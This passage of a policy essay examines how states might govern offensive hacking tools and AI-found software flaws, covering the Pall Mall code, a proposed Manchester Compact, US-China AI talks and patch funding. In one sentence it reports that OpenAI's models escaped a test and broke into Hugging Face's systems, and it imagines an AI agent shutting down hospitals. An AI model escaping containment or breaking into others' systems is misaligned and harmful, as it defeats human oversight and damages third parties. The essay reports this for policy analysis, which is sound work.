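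Under the code, a state that buys exploits should check its suppliers, record who approved each use and let an independent authority review what it does. It should also look for ways to exclude irresponsible suppliers from government contracts. Two other provisions address problems from earlier cases. Governments should encourage agencies and companies to secure their tools against leaks, which the NSA failed to do with EternalBlue. They should also try to stop people who learned to hack in government service from using those skills irresponsibly after they leave.

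The code commits states only to "defining an evaluation process" for the flaws they discover. The United States already has such a process, and it allows agencies to keep flaws secret. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, which lobbied for the code to protect honest researchers, points out that governments don't have to tell the software's maker when they buy or exploit a zero-day. The code also accepts national security and defence as legitimate purposes, so an intelligence service can do most of what it did before.

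Guidelines for companies followed on 11 November 2026. Under these, sellers should vet their customers and stop supporting a tool when serious misuse is a credible risk. *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* (Martin, 2026) reports that 43 countries attended the conference but only 14 governments endorsed the guidelines, about half as many as had signed the earlier code. The guidelines carry no penalties. *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026) quotes Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, who said there is no clear way to track what governments do to carry out either the code or the guidelines.

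The only real pressure the process can apply is financial. If the governments that signed stopped buying from any broker that also supplied criminals or repressive states, the broker would have to choose between customers. But British intelligence estimates that about 100 countries have bought commercial hacking tools, so the 27 signatories are at most about a quarter of the buyers. Martin reports that some participants also complained that Britain and France were trying to restrict other countries' access while promoting their own spyware industries. DeSombre Bernsen recommends using alliances like this one to counter China's growing dominance, which gives China little reason to see the process as neutral.

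AI may reduce how much of the problem the code covers. Panagiotopoulos notes that the code doesn't apply to tools governments develop themselves. An agency that bought a WordPress exploit from a broker had a supplier to vet. If the agency now uses a model to find the flaw itself for $25, it buys no exploit, and most of the code no longer applies.

### What the Manchester Compact would cover

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants to agree a "Manchester Compact" there. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts can check developers' work, and AI stays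 "out of the hands of bad actors".

Such a pact would cover some of what has happened this year. OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems, which is plainly an incident a developer should report. Governments could also use independent checks to learn how good a new model is at hacking before criminals get something similar.

But the proposal doesn't mention software flaws that governments keep. If a spy agency uses a well-controlled model to find the printer flaw and saves it for later, humans are in control throughout and nothing has gone wrong with the AI. The last aim is unlikely to help, because governments rarely think of their own spies as bad actors.

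The duty to be open about risks could even add to states' stockpiles of flaws, depending on how states write it. If "what developers know" includes the flaws their models find, and developers must tell governments first, the compact would bring Europe and America closer to China's reporting rule. It would be safer to define an incident as something a model did, and to report flaws to whoever can fix them.

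Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. That seems right, since the two countries develop nearly all the strongest models and had begun their own talks two months earlier.

### Talks between the United States and China

Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026) reported that Washington wanted to use those talks to discuss cooperation on monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI. *What the US-China AI talks are really about* (Stan, 2026) cites a similar report from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei.

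President Xi Jinping then visited Washington in late September. According to China's account of the meeting, described in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi told President Trump that the two sides could jointly prevent the misuse of AI. They agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *China and the US agree* (ABC News, 2026) adds that they promised to speed up work on military crisis communications.

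ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements of the dialogue, and neither quoted passage mentions hacking or software flaws. The next round was due by November, but it is unclear whether it took place. So far, the two governments have a way to talk but have made no known commitment about what either may do with a flaw.

The channel could still be useful when it is unclear who is behind an attack. Suppose an AI agent running on servers in China starts shutting down American hospitals. It might belong to the Chinese state, to a criminal gang that rented the servers, or to a company that lost control of a test. The UN text of 2021 warns that the apparent origin of an attack may not be enough to blame a state. A quick call could stop the United States from retaliating against the wrong people. But nobody would have a reason to call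 about a flaw that someone is keeping secret.

### Why nobody can check a promise

Suppose the United States and China went much further and promised to report every flaw they found. If one found 100 flaws and reported 90, while the other found 90 and reported them all, an outside observer would see 90 reports from each and couldn't tell which country had withheld some.

An agreement to limit stockpiles of secret flaws would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missile silos, but the description of a flaw may fit on a single page, and an agency can keep copies anywhere. An agency also couldn't show inspectors its flaws without giving away the secrets. An agency with a good AI model may have no stockpile to inspect, because it could find new flaws when it needed them.

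A promise that nobody can check depends on fear of exposure. If a state would gain 1 by breaking it and lose 5 if caught, the state benefits from breaking it unless the chance of getting caught is above 20%. EternalBlue came to light only through a theft. Even when investigators catch someone using a zero-day, they usually can't tell whether the attacker had kept it for three years or found it last week.

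Other promises are easier to check. Buying an exploit involves a seller and a payment, so breaches of the Pall Mall code can sometimes be discovered. An AI incident usually has a victim, such as Hugging Face, who may report it if the developer doesn't. An international agreement is therefore more likely to restrain purchases and dangerous tests than stockpiles.

AI might make a partial check on stockpiles possible, though this idea doesn't come from a published source. An independent body could run a good model on widely used code and compare the flaws it found with those each state had reported. If a state had reported 80% of the minor flaws but only 40% of those that let an attacker break in remotely, it would appear to be keeping the useful ones. This wouldn't prove anything about a particular flaw, and a state could disguise the pattern by holding back some minor flaws too. The check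 would also require states to report under their own names.

Intelligence services have little reason to accept even that much. Alexandra Paulus of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs told Panagiotopoulos that many governments consider commercial hacking tools important to their security and are unlikely to submit to any mechanism that holds them to account. These governments will often sign an agreement only if it includes an exception for national security.

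Criminals are not party to agreements between states. The UN norms address them indirectly, through the norm that a state should not knowingly let others use its territory for internationally wrongful acts. But a government that tolerates a ransomware gang can claim it didn't know, and a gang with a downloaded model may be working from several countries at once.

### Repairs that need no agreement

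A body that searched widely used code to catch states breaking an agreement would probably do more good by getting the flaws it found fixed. One government can pay for this work without waiting for others. The fixes make its own hospitals and companies safer whether or not its rivals do the same, and anyone can check them by reading the repaired code.

In early November, up to 4,458 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects were still unfixed. If each engineer fixed two a week, about 50 engineers could clear that list in a year. At £200,000 each, they would cost £10 million, or 2% of the £500 million that the British government says its budget put into testing advanced AI, AI-powered defences and protecting public services. The actual cost would be higher, because some repairs, such as the one for PHP2Shell, are much harder. But it would still be small for a government,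 and the PHP Foundation's experience suggests that funding a few more people makes a real difference.

The argument from self-interest starts from the fact that others can find the same flaw, so a state can rarely be sure it alone knows of one in shared code. A state that fixes a flaw gives up a weapon, but it may also take that weapon away from a rival and any gang that knows of it.

The objection is that the same fix protects the rival. Repairing Linux also repairs the Linux servers in a foreign ministry, so an intelligence service may lose its only source of information about a planned attack. DeSombre Bernsen describes how America's efforts to secure software, together with the dominance of its technology companies, work against its ability to hack.

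Which side is right depends largely on how likely the rival is to have the same flaw. If the chance is 5.7%, the yearly rate at which flaws in the RAND collection became public, fixing a flaw is the better choice only if the harm from the rival using it would be about 18 times the benefit of using it oneself. If AI raises the chance to 30%, the harm needs to be only about three times the benefit. A heavily networked country could easily face harm on that scale, especially if harm from criminals is counted, but a state with few exposed computers might still prefer to keep the flaw.

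This reasoning applies best to code that everyone uses. It is weaker for software used almost entirely in a rival's ministries, because a state that repaired it would protect none of its own people. Chinese routers and cameras fall in between, since criminals hijack them to attack people in other countries.

### Sharing fixes and paying to install them

Sharing a fix with a rival too early can also reveal the flaw. A protective filter for PHP2Shell, sent to Chinese cloud companies in September, could have shown the industry ministry where the flaw was while American servers were still vulnerable. Sharing on release day avoids most of that risk. A government could also pay for fixes to old versions of PHP that the project no longer repairs, and let anyone use them. These fixes would help in every country, and the flaw would no longer be secret by then.

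A state that pays its own organisations to install patches faster largely avoids the intelligence objection. The fix is already public, so British spies lose nothing further if a British hospital installs it tonight instead of next month. Faster patching also addresses the attacks that do most of the known damage. Hakmeh (2026) writes in *Europe faces faster cyberattacks than ever* that AI has made attacks easier to start, but that most still exploit old and familiar weaknesses.

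Such payments would have to cover not just software but also the staff a hospital needs to test updates and the spare machines it needs while others restart. A grant that pays only for a new security product would do little to shorten the delay in patching. Even a hospital that installs every patch within a day would remain vulnerable to flaws that nobody has reported.
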